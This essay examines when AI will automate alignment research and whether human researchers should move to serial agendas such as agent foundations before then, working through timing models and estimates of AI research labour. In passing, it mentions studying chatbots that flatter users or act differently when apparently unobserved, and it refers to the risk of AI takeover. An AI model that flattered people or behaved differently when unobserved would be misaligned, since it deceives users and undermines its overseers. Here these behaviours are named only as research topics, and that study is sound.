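# When AI will automate research, and whether alignment researchers should move to serial agendas before then

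## Serial research and the advice to move to it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who build them. Alignment research covers very different activities. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, includes value learning (teaching a model objectives that match human ones) and scalable oversight (keeping a model aligned when people cannot directly evaluate what it produces). Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings. Control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if the model is hostile. A much smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals and optimisation are.

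Many people in the field expect AI to do a growing share of alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe this as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI, in which research agents take over more of the work as they improve. They doubt that it will go well, because much of the research has no clear criteria of success. If it goes at least partly to plan, human researchers have to decide which problems to work on now and which to leave for AI. One piece of advice is to move to serial research, whose steps must follow one another, because AI labour will soon make it easy to do research that can be split into parallel tasks.

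### Work that divides and work that does not

Parallel work is research that many people, or many copies of an AI, can divide among themselves and do at the same time. For example, when observing the behaviour of current models, one person can test whether a chatbot flatters its users while another tests whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, and neither has to wait for the other. The number of observations therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of observers.

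Serial work is research whose steps must follow one another, so adding people does little to speed it up. For example, a researcher might try to build a new theoretical framework for what it means for a mind to have a goal. They propose a definition, work with it until they find where it fails, and then rebuild it to address that failure. Nobody can start on the third version before the second has failed. Such work is limited by serial time, which is the calendar time available for successive steps, rather than by total hours of labour.

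*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* classifies a research direction as parallel if it has many threads that people can advance with little overlap, as in control or the study of model psychology. A direction is serial if it has a central bottleneck that nobody yet understands well enough to split, as in most agent foundations work. The essay separates this distinction from how long each task takes. For example, a high-quality training dataset takes a long time to build, but a hundred teams can build a hundred at once, so the work is parallel.

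Most alignment research is partly serial and partly parallel. In interpretability, a large team can divide up the labelling of a model's components, but someone first has to decide what counts as a good explanation of a component, and that may take several failed attempts, one after another.

The distinction is older than current language models. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) thought faster economic growth would hurt the effort to build "friendly" AI, his term at the time for aligned AI. He reasoned that growth puts more people to work on both safe and unsafe AI, but unsafe AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates his reason, which is that safety work depends more on insights that build on one another.

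### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, put numbers on this idea. He was answering researchers who said that their work advanced AI capabilities a little but alignment more, and was therefore good on balance. His model concerns the alignment of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and it has three assumptions:

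- Aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research.
- Of these, 900 divide into parallel chunks of five years each. A team of 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people could finish them in ten, if a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900).
- The other 100 form four chunks of 25 serial years each, and nobody can finish any of the four in less than 25 years.

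The four long chunks can run in parallel, but each takes 25 years, so the job takes at least that long. Forty people can finish in 25 years if four of them take one long chunk each and the other 36 do five short chunks each. With n people, the job takes about max(25, 1,000/n) years, so adding people beyond 40 does not shorten it.

If AGI is 26 years off and alignment has to work by then, there is one year to spare. Suppose a trade would complete all 900 years of parallel research immediately but bring AGI two years closer. That would leave 24 years for the four serial chunks, which each take 25. All four would be unfinished when AGI arrives, which is fatal in this model. Adding more parallel work to the trade wouldn't help, because the serial chunks determine the finishing date.

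This result depends heavily on AGI being 26 years away. If AGI is 40 years away, the same trade does no harm, since the long chunks finish in year 25 and the deadline only moves to year 38. If AGI is 20 years away, the project would fail even without the trade. The sharp difference in outcomes comes from treating the 25 years as known exactly. If the length of the serial part is uncertain, the trade reduces the chance of finishing in time by the probability that this part takes between 24 and 26 years, which could be large or small. Soares called this a toy model and said that his real picture was more complicated. Outside the model, he held that serial work is the actual bottleneck in alignment, and that people would have a handful of years at best once early AGI existed.

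### The case for long serial chunks

Soares drew his evidence for that from the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. Soares also saw a slower pattern in fields such as analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. A field develops around subtly wrong concepts, and then a new generation replaces them because it has learned enough of the technical machinery to see the problem and is young enough to find another approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of frantic effort at the end will not be enough, however many people join. By that standard, he considered 25 years fast.

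The two patterns support different estimates. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, from his first idea in 1907 to the final equations in 1915, so a lone theorist's retreat can fit into a decade. The estimate rises to 25 years and beyond because of the turnover of generations. That argument is also less certain to apply to alignment, a young field with few entrenched concepts for a new generation to overthrow. Both patterns come from famous successes in pure theory, where serial work is to be expected.

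Soares later observed that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Workers stack if a skilled team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each newcomer with a strong vision set off in a new direction without speeding up anyone else's work. Ten such people give the field ten chances of success, but none of their programmes finishes earlier. One reader with experience of academic research estimated that two competent researchers on the same novel problem have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive. The same reader thought that research groups undervalue good managers. If so, better organisation could partly fix the failure to stack.

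Readers of the toy model objected more broadly that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial of human activities. Engineering parallelises well, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. If alignment resembles engineering, more money and people can provide most of what it needs.

Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. The 2013 MIRI blog essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* sets out the view behind this reply, using causality as its example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. On this view, a large workforce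 is useful at the last stage but much less so at the first, where people tend to think they have captured an idea in mathematics when they have left part of it out.

The two sides agree that engineers can work in parallel once a framework exists. They disagree about whether alignment needs a new framework, and one well-chosen example from the history of ideas cannot settle that. Some of Soares's critics think a less rigorous craft may be enough. People would learn to align each AI well enough to get its help aligning the next, slightly stronger one. That could work if capabilities grow slowly enough for the craft to keep up.

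### The recommendation, premise by premise

In 2022 Soares warned against hastening AGI. He wanted far more effort on agent foundations than it was getting, but he did not tell everyone to move there, and he was too pessimistic about the approach to want humanity to depend on it. The advice to move also relies on the idea that copies of an AI researcher are extra workers, who in the toy model shorten only the parallel part of the work.

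*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives a recent version of the advice. Writing in March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running a defined experiment or implementing a published method, within 6 to 12 months. He expected people to keep the work of turning vague worries into precise questions, and of judging which questions matter, for at least 18 months. He concluded that funders should stop paying for the capacity to implement things and pay for people with good judgement. He divides the work slightly differently from Soares, because he counts some theoretical work, such as proving a lemma when the strategy is already clear, among the tasks that AI will soon do. He also guessed that AI would master well-scoped theory only 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning, which is a very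 short delay compared with a 25-year chunk.

Stated in full, the argument for moving runs as follows:

1. Alignment needs some serial research that would take people many years.
2. AI will make parallel alignment research cheap well before it can do the serial kind.
3. AI researchers will have enough time to do the parallel work that people leave undone.
4. AI researchers will not have enough time to do the serial work from the beginning.
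5. People who start serial work now can get far enough for it to count.
6. What they gain exceeds the switching cost, meaning the time, output, skill and position a researcher loses by changing agenda.
7. Therefore human researchers should move to serial work now.

The first premise is about the nature of the problem, and forecasts of AI progress are irrelevant to it. The other five depend on three unknowns.

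The *arrival date* is when automated alignment research becomes available. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the bar for such research at the level of top human experts or above, and here it also means that the AI systems need little human help. Premises 5 and 6 depend on this date. A researcher who needs three years to become useful in a new field gets seven productive years if the date is ten years away, and none if it is two years away. Premise 5 may also hold if a theory is left unfinished, as long as AI researchers can complete it.

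Premise 2 depends on *abruptness*, meaning how quickly AI goes from assisting researchers a little to replacing them. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts a gradual transition, with AI taking on much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help meaningfully with threat modelling (working out how an AI system might cause harm). A gradual transition can leave years in which AI does the parallel work and people do the serial work. If AI learns to do both within a few months, there won't be time to establish that division of labour.

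The *window* is the time between the arrival date and transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough that alignment must already work when somebody builds it. Premises 3 and 4 together require the window to be long enough for the parallel work but too short for the serial work. With Soares's chunks and AI researchers who work at human pace, that means more than 5 years and less than 25. AI may get through successive steps faster than people do, and at ten times the human pace the range shrinks to between six months and two and a half years.

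Depending on how these unknowns turn out, a researcher who moves to serial work today could get any of four verdicts.

- The shift is *premature* if the researcher should make it eventually but would do better to wait. In the toy model, with AGI 60 years off, a serial chunk can start at any point in the next 35 years. Meanwhile there may be urgent parallel work to do, and theorists often need experimental results to think about.
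- It is *well timed* if moving now achieves more than staying put and more than moving later. With AGI 26 years off, the four long chunks have to start within a year.
- It is *too late* if the serial work was needed but can no longer get far enough to count. With AGI 20 years off, the researcher should have started five years ago. Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, has since said that too little time remains for it to have much effect.
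- It is *irrelevant* if the choice makes no real difference to whether alignment succeeds. This happens if the first premise is false and alignment needs no long serial work. It also happens if AI researchers can do 25 years of successive steps in one year and have three years in which to do it.

A shift to serial research that comes too late can look like an irrelevant one, because neither changes anything, but an earlier start would have helped only in the first case. People who expect the shift to be irrelevant sometimes say that most of the safety work that matters will be done by AI at "crunch time", and that present work is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that this view may reflect its holders' shortage of ideas, but grants that it has some logic if AI comes to dominate alignment research.

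## A simple model of when a shift pays

An hour of work against a distant danger can be worth far more in one decade than in another. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

He gave one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger was greater, that another part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had started later, she would have known better what to work on.

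Ord also listed four reasons to work early:

- *Course setting.* If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort by finding out sooner.
- *Self-improvement.* A skill is worth more to someone who has longer to use it.
- *Growth.* Early work can bring in money and people. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- *Serial depth.* Long serial research may have to begin early to finish in time.

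Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else on the list. He didn't know how many years ahead such research would have to begin, or whether an early start would make up for the risk of working on the wrong problem. His examples from business covered a couple of years at most. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much.

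Those guesses reflect when they were made. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended about a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by a turn to research on specific risks. That decade has passed, and in *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, Ord put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, only 12 years away. His original schedule now calls for research on specific risks, and the figure of a tenth is out of date.

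One part of the nearsightedness argument has become stronger, though. Ord pointed out that early research might be wasted because later tools would make the same work easier, and an automated researcher would be an extreme example of such a tool. Whether a person should do serial research now therefore depends on how much of it AI could do in the time available.

### The latest useful start

The model below is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers make for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. It has five inputs:

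- S is the number of serial years the agenda needs, at the pace of human researchers.
- A is the arrival date, in years from now.
- c is the switching cost, counted only in years.
- W is the length of the window in years.
- k is the serial speed-up, the number of years of successive human steps that AI completes in one calendar year.

During the window, AI supplies kW serial years. People have to supply the remaining S − kW before automated research arrives, and they also lose c years to the switch. The latest useful start, in years from now, is therefore

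L = A − c − (S − kW)

If L is negative, the last useful moment has passed. If kW is at least S, AI can do the whole agenda by itself and nobody needs to start early.

Suppose the agenda needs 12 serial years, switching costs one year and AI works through successive steps at five times the human pace (S = 12, c = 1, k = 5). Four combinations of arrival date and window then produce four different verdicts:

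| Arrival (A) | Window (W) | Serial years from AI | Serial years people must supply | Latest start (L) | Verdict on moving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 10 | 2 | 1 | Well timed |
| 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 7 | −4 | Too late |
| 4 years | 3 years | 15 | 0 | none needed | Irrelevant |
| 15 years | 2 years | 10 | 2 | 12 | Premature |

If automated research is four years away and the window is two years, a researcher who moves now spends one year switching and has three productive years. She needs only two, so she can delay the move by at most a year. If the window is one year, her three years of work and AI's five total eight, four fewer than the agenda requires.

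In the last row she can safely wait. Ord's argument from nearsightedness is a reason to do so, since in 12 years she could learn a lot about which agenda is worth the effort.

The model makes two important simplifications. It assumes that automated research arrives all at once, although in practice it may come gradually. It also assumes that AI researchers pick up the human work exactly where it stopped, although they may get little out of a theory someone else left unfinished.

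### The window matters more than the arrival date

If automated research arrives a year later, L rises by one year. If the window is a year longer, L rises by k years, which is five in this example. The first three rows of the table differ only in the window, and lengthening it by two years changes the result from "too late" to "irrelevant".

Moving to serial work now changes the outcome only if the window falls within a narrow range. With automated research four years away, the agenda fails if the window is shorter than 1.8 years, even if people start today. If the window is 2.4 years or longer, AI can finish the agenda without them. The range between these limits is about seven months wide. Its width is (A − c)/k, the productive years people have before automated research arrives divided by the speed-up. If AI works at ten times the human pace, the range shrinks to less than four months.

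Nobody can forecast the window that precisely, so a researcher who expects automated research within a few years can't know that her move is well timed. At best, she can say that the window has some chance of falling in the band, and that she is switching because of that chance.

By the same arithmetic, if governments or companies delayed transformative AI by six months after automated research had arrived, automated researchers would gain 2.5 serial years. That is almost as much as the three productive years a person has before automated research arrives in the first three rows.

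The length of the agenda matters slightly more than the window, in proportional terms. In the first row, a 10% error in S changes L by 1.2 years, compared with 1 year for the same error in W or k and 0.4 years for A. Estimates of S also differ by much more than 10%. Soares's toy model has serial chunks of 25 years, while Ord's business examples ran to about two. If S is 2, AI needs less than five months to complete the whole agenda, but if S is 25, the latest start in the first row was 12 years ago. Two people with the same AI forecasts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to move because they disagree about S.

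### A later date can make moving now less urgent

A researcher who starts now succeeds if L is at least zero. If she starts d years from now, she succeeds only if L is at least d. The value of starting now instead of waiting d years is therefore the probability that L lies between 0 and d.

This is why longer timelines can make serial research more likely to succeed while weakening the case for starting it immediately. Suppose the window is two years. If automated research is two years away, L is −1 and the effort fails. If it is four years away, the effort succeeds but has to start within a year. If it is 15 years away, people have 14 productive years to do two years of work, so success is much more secure and there is little reason to hurry. As the arrival date moves further away, the urgency of moving first rises and then falls.

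In practice the date is unknown. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that disagreement among experts should lead people to spread their expectations over many years. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years from now, and he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He warns that planning around a single date ignores most of this information.

Ord's figures can go into the model if the window is always two years. A researcher who switches now then succeeds only if transformative AI is at least five years away: one year for switching, two for the human share of the work and two for AI's share. On Ord's probabilities, the chance of that is about 80%. If she waits seven years, she succeeds only if transformative AI comes in 2038 or later, which he considers as likely as not. Moving now instead of in 2033 therefore raises her chance of success by about 30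 percentage points, assuming the agenda is the right one and needs 12 years. Without help from AI, she would need 13 years, and her chance of finishing in time would be slightly under half.

Ord did a similar calculation for writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He concluded that uncertainty about the date removes only a fifth of a book's expected value. He also guessed that when somebody's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He lists foundational research and major career changes as examples of such options, and thinks that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue them.

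The average latest start can mislead. In the three rows of the table that have a latest start, L is 1, −4 and 12, so its average is 3. A researcher who thought these three equally likely might conclude that she could safely wait three years. By then it would be too late in the case where L is 1, the only one in which starting immediately would have made a difference.

In a more detailed model of when to spend money, good timing is similarly worth most when AGI is near. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) calculates how fast funders should spend their capital to improve the chances that AGI goes well. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule was 39% better than a low constant rate of spending if the median date for AGI was 2030, 15% better if it was 2040 and 12% better if it was 2050. Unlike researchers, money earns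 interest until it is spent and has no switching cost. Cook and Corlouer also acknowledge that their model deals poorly with research that happens independently of the funders' spending, which matters most when timelines are long.

### When the length of the work is unknown

The four verdicts depend on the agenda needing exactly 12 serial years, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop a theory that does not exist yet. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a practical fusion reactor and the Goldbach conjecture, an old unsolved problem about prime numbers, as other cases where the amount of work required is very unclear.

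Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) works out what this kind of ignorance implies for AI safety. If a problem is about as likely to take one unit of work as ten or a hundred, then going from one unit to two raises the chance of success about as much as going from ten to twenty. The value of an extra unit is therefore roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will receive before the solution is needed. This favours preparing for AI that comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on that scenario and each person's work will be a larger share of the total.

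In reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt used the idea to compare safety work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI in 20 to 70 years. He multiplied three ratios: how likely the early scenario was compared with the late one, how much more relevant present work was to the early one, and how much more work the late one would eventually receive. The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

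In a second calculation, he assumed that all work attracts more work in proportion. The ratio then fell to about 0.66, which favours the late scenario. He expected the truth to lie between the two. The inputs are very rough, since most are guesses from only five people. Using all the lowest guesses in the first calculation gives a ratio of about 0.1, and using all the highest gives about 150.

The reasoning survives the poor inputs, and it changes the verdicts in the model of serial research. Suppose that S could be anywhere from 1 to 100 years, and that each doubling within this range is equally likely. Someone who moves now adds A − c serial years to the kW that AI supplies. If the total is H, the chance that it is enough is ln(H)/ln(100). With the same four combinations of arrival date and window, the chances are:

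| Arrival and window | Without human serial work | If people move in two years | If people move now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, then 2 | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| 4 years, then 1 | 35% | 39% | 45% |
| 4 years, then 3 | 59% | 60% | 63% |
| 15 years, then 2 | 50% | 67% | 69% |

People now have the strongest reason to hurry in the case that looked too late, with a one-year window. Moving now instead of in two years raises the chance of success there by about six percentage points, compared with less than four in the case that looked well timed. AI supplies only five serial years in the one-year window, so two more years from people add a lot. The chance of success is highest with a three-year window, where AI supplies 15 serial years, but moving now adds the least there, about two points. Human work still helps in that case because the agenda may need more than 15 years.

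These percentages depend on an arbitrary range for S. They also depend heavily on AI being able to continue a theory that people left unfinished. If AI had to start over, human work would add nothing in the first three rows, because AI would have time within the window to finish any agenda that people can finish in three years.

In the model, an agenda that ends one year short is worth nothing, but half of a theory of goals could still help someone notice a flaw in a training method. If partial results have value, a researcher who starts a year after the latest useful date loses about a year of progress rather than the agenda's whole value. A "well timed" move is then less urgent than the model implies, and a "too late" one may still be worthwhile.

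### When the agenda may be the wrong one

The percentages above also assume that finishing the agenda solves the problem. If a finished agenda has only a 10% chance of solving it, the six-point gain from hurrying falls to 0.6 points. A researcher has to compare this with what she would achieve by staying where she is. A small chance of a decisive theory may be worth more than a reliable but minor improvement to an evaluation method, but she can't judge whether it is from the length of the timelines.

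A theorist who has chosen the wrong agenda may not find out quickly. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu models someone who comes up with approaches to a problem and divides limited effort among them. When an approach fails, the cause could be a bad idea or a hard problem. The best strategy in his model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. A theorist with no results after three years faces the same ambiguity, and if timelines are short, she may resolve it too late to start any other agenda usefully.

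The value of moving also depends on who else is working on the agenda. A second researcher on a strictly serial agenda can check proofs or take over if the first one quits, but won't make it finish sooner. The case for moving is therefore strongest for agendas that nobody competent is already pursuing. A hundred people moving to the same agenda would add very little.

One reader of *A note about differential technological development*, which contains Soares's toy model, argued that putting serial work first makes most sense if somebody can assign researchers to the right problems. The case for it is weaker if people have to learn from parallel research which problems those are. For example, experiments on current models might show that one definition of a goal has no counterpart in real systems, and save a theorist from spending ten years on it.

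### Why too little time can favour more teams

When the window is only one year, people and AI together supply 8 of the 12 serial years the agenda needs, and adding more people does not help. But a different agenda might need only six serial years. Nobody knows in advance which one, but several teams can look for it at the same time, even though each team's research is serial.

Suppose one agenda in ten is both correct and short enough to finish in eight serial years. A single team has a 10% chance of picking such an agenda, and so do ten teams that all work on the same one. If the ten teams choose different agendas that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

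In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of the alignment research training programme MATS, argued for more teams partly on these grounds. He wrote that if timelines are short, the existing teams may not have enough serial time. He wanted the field to pursue agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning that whatever ruins one is unlikely to ruin the others. He also thought that a field without settled basic concepts needs more plans, especially for the worst case. He preferred the growth to come from many small teams, because organisations lose focus when they outgrow their ability to manage research.

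Soares's observation that newcomers set off in new directions looks less discouraging from this point of view. New directions are a problem if they all take 30 years, but if some take five, the newcomers are doing what Kidd asks for.

In *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested a more extreme version, with a hundred or a thousand small teams, each made up of a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager. He expected perhaps 1% of them to succeed. With a hundred independent teams, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Another contributor, Brendan Long, proposed helping individual theorists work faster by taking over their chores and having experts answer their questions. If such support doubled a theorist's pace, the seven years of serial work that people must do with a one-year window would take three and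 a half. The latest useful start would move from four years ago to six months ago, still slightly too late.

These figures for groups of teams are too optimistic if the agendas fail for a shared reason. For instance, every team might rely on the same mistaken picture of how advanced AI will work. If every workable agenda needs 12 serial years, no number of teams will finish one in eight years.

People who can lead the teams are also scarce. Kidd considered research leads the main bottleneck, because they have to choose a problem and judge progress in a field with little empirical feedback. Engineers and other contributors are much easier to train. He cited Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. MIRI, by contrast, hired five people as soon as one promising lead joined, despite a long hiring freeze. These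 are anecdotes from someone whose organisation trains researchers, but they suggest that money alone won't produce a hundred good teams.

Training leads takes serial time as well. Kidd has said that researchers take a long time to train, often need an apprenticeship and often drop out. If a new lead needs three years of training and automated research is four years away, the new team gets one productive year before AI can replace it. Short timelines therefore favour new teams mainly where capable leads already exist. Instead of joining the many theorists on the best-known serial agenda, an experienced researcher who concludes that it is too long could start a team on a neglected one.

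A short window can also be a reason to stay in research that divides easily. The parallel chunks in Soares's toy model take five years each, so AI researchers working at five times the human pace need a year to finish one. If the window lasts nine months, they cannot finish any chunk they start from scratch, however many copies are running. Any chunks that people had already finished would be work that AI could not have done in time.

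## How gradual or abrupt automation changes the result

AI can add researchers who work in parallel, and it can make successive research steps faster. Only faster steps directly relieve a serial bottleneck. In one year, 10,000 copies of an AI that works at human pace supply 10,000 person-years of labour but only one serial year. A single copy that works ten times as fast supplies ten serial years in the same time.

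Extra copies of an AI system can still help a serial agenda indirectly. If a theorist can list ten candidate definitions in advance, ten copies can test them at the same time.

AI may well become much faster than people without becoming much smarter. The independent writer Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that circuits switch far more quickly than neurons, and that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to the speed of human thought. The timing of the extra speed also matters. If AI makes theorists twice as fast two years before it can replace them, they get more done in those two years than the model in the previous section allows for.

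### Finnveden's 15,000 researchers

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much of both things AI could supply. He imagined a cautious coalition of companies or countries that is some months ahead of its competitors. It develops AI at full speed until going further would create a serious risk of AI takeover. Then it stops and puts all its AI to work on alignment until the others catch up. For each month of lead, he made these assumptions:

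- The coalition trains a language model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. The same chips can then run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens per second. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)
- A hundred tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work.
- Those hundred tokens come from ten parallel streams of ten tokens each.
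- Each stream produces 50 tokens per second.
- AI works 24 hours a day and people work eight.

An AI researcher generates ten tokens, the equivalent of one second of human thought, in a fifth of a second, so it thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works three times as many hours, so it does 15 months of human research in one month. Finnveden estimated the number of these researchers at 15,000.

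His inputs seem to give a larger number. Each AI researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens per second, 500 in total, so 20 million tokens per second are enough for 40,000 researchers. His lower figure appears to count the longer working day in each researcher's speed but not in the total labour.

The difference hardly matters for serial work. In a one-month lead, 15,000 AI researchers working at 15 times the human pace would provide 18,750 person-years, about twenty times the parallel work in Soares's toy model. But at that pace, one of his five-year parallel chunks takes four months and a 25-year serial chunk takes 20 months, so the AI researchers would not finish a single chunk during the lead. Most of them would also have nothing to do, because the toy model contains only 184 chunks and each needs only one researcher.

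Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power over four months instead of twelve. The coalition could then run 100 times as many researchers, but each would still do only 15 months of work per month.

The serial speed-up depends heavily on the assumed number of parallel streams. If the hundred tokens had to be generated one after another, the AI would take two seconds to do a second of human research. With its longer working day, it would do research at 1.5 times the human pace. There would be ten times as many AI researchers, so total labour would stay the same, but a 25-year chunk would take almost 17 years. Finnveden admitted he more or less made up the figure of a hundred tokens, and the ten streams were also an assumption.

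### What has changed since 2023

The number of AI workers that a company can run has grown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Some of the increase pays for training and infrastructure, but it also allows far more streams to run at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates about 7 million, by comparing the tokens that OpenAI can produce with those that a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could run 7 million alignment theorists.

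The evidence on serial speed is weaker. Finnveden's companion essay, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, gave 10 to 100 tokens per second for the models of the time. In *Speed vs intelligence*, the software developer Alderson remembers frontier models running at 30 to 60 tokens per second and says he was surprised by how quickly that changed. His account is based on his experience as a user, but it suggests that 50 tokens per second is now a low estimate.

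Generating tokens faster speeds up research less if each step needs more tokens. Finnveden's hundred tokens per second come to 2.9 million per eight-hour day. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* treats low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday as a benchmark for future systems, and says that few people measure this number. If a human workday's worth of research took 29 million tokens, the coalition would have a tenth of the labour. If the extra tokens also had to be generated one after another, the speed-up would fall from 15 to 1.5. A note on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* acknowledges that this title may be a bad summary of what happens when AI spends much more computation on each problem.

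Human supervision could slow AI researchers further. Finnveden warned that if alignment methods rely on it, research can go no faster than the supervisors' speed and number permit. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law to this kind of problem. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

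1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose AI is 15 times faster at everything except human review, which takes 10% of the original time. The whole project then goes only 6.25 times faster. If review takes 20%, the speed-up is slightly less than fourfold. Running more AI researchers would not change either figure.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Finnveden's estimate counts how many researchers AI could supply, but not how many the research could use. Economists have a standard way to allow for duplicated effort. In the model set out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the rate of technological progress is proportional to

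A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the current level of technology and R is research output. The β term reflects that ideas get harder to find. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. For example, if λ is 0.5, 100 times as much research produces 10 times as much progress.

In this kind of model, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. His interviewer in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* similarly said that OpenAI could not make algorithms improve arbitrarily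 fast by running a trillion copies of GPT-3, its language model from 2020.

Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for running AI agents in teams also counts. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. If current methods can coordinate only 1,000 AI researchers on a problem, running 15,000 achieves no more than running 1,000.

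He thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint in the past. Automation could change this, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then produce still better algorithms. What happens next depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the standard models still apply. Where they predict an explosion in AI progress, one happens on the usual schedule.
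- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Standard models can give dramatic results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research elsewhere. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. Trammell says that past growth rates cannot establish such results without an estimate of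 how fast parallelisation technology improves, which hardly anyone has studied. He doesn't claim that the results are wrong.

Two obstacles keep AI research from being perfectly parallel. The first is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run.

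The other obstacle is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that runs many threads at once, with separate processes for ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. Its main coordination problem is deciding which threads to advance, which results to pass on and which branches to stop.

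AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with machines could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. There would still be a limit on that number, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach it.

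### What the ceiling implies for alignment

Trammell is writing about technological progress in general, so the consequences for alignment have to be inferred. The most important is that if parallelisation technology lags behind, the window between automated research and transformative AI will be longer. A limit on parallel research can therefore help a serial alignment agenda by slowing capabilities research and giving the agenda more time.

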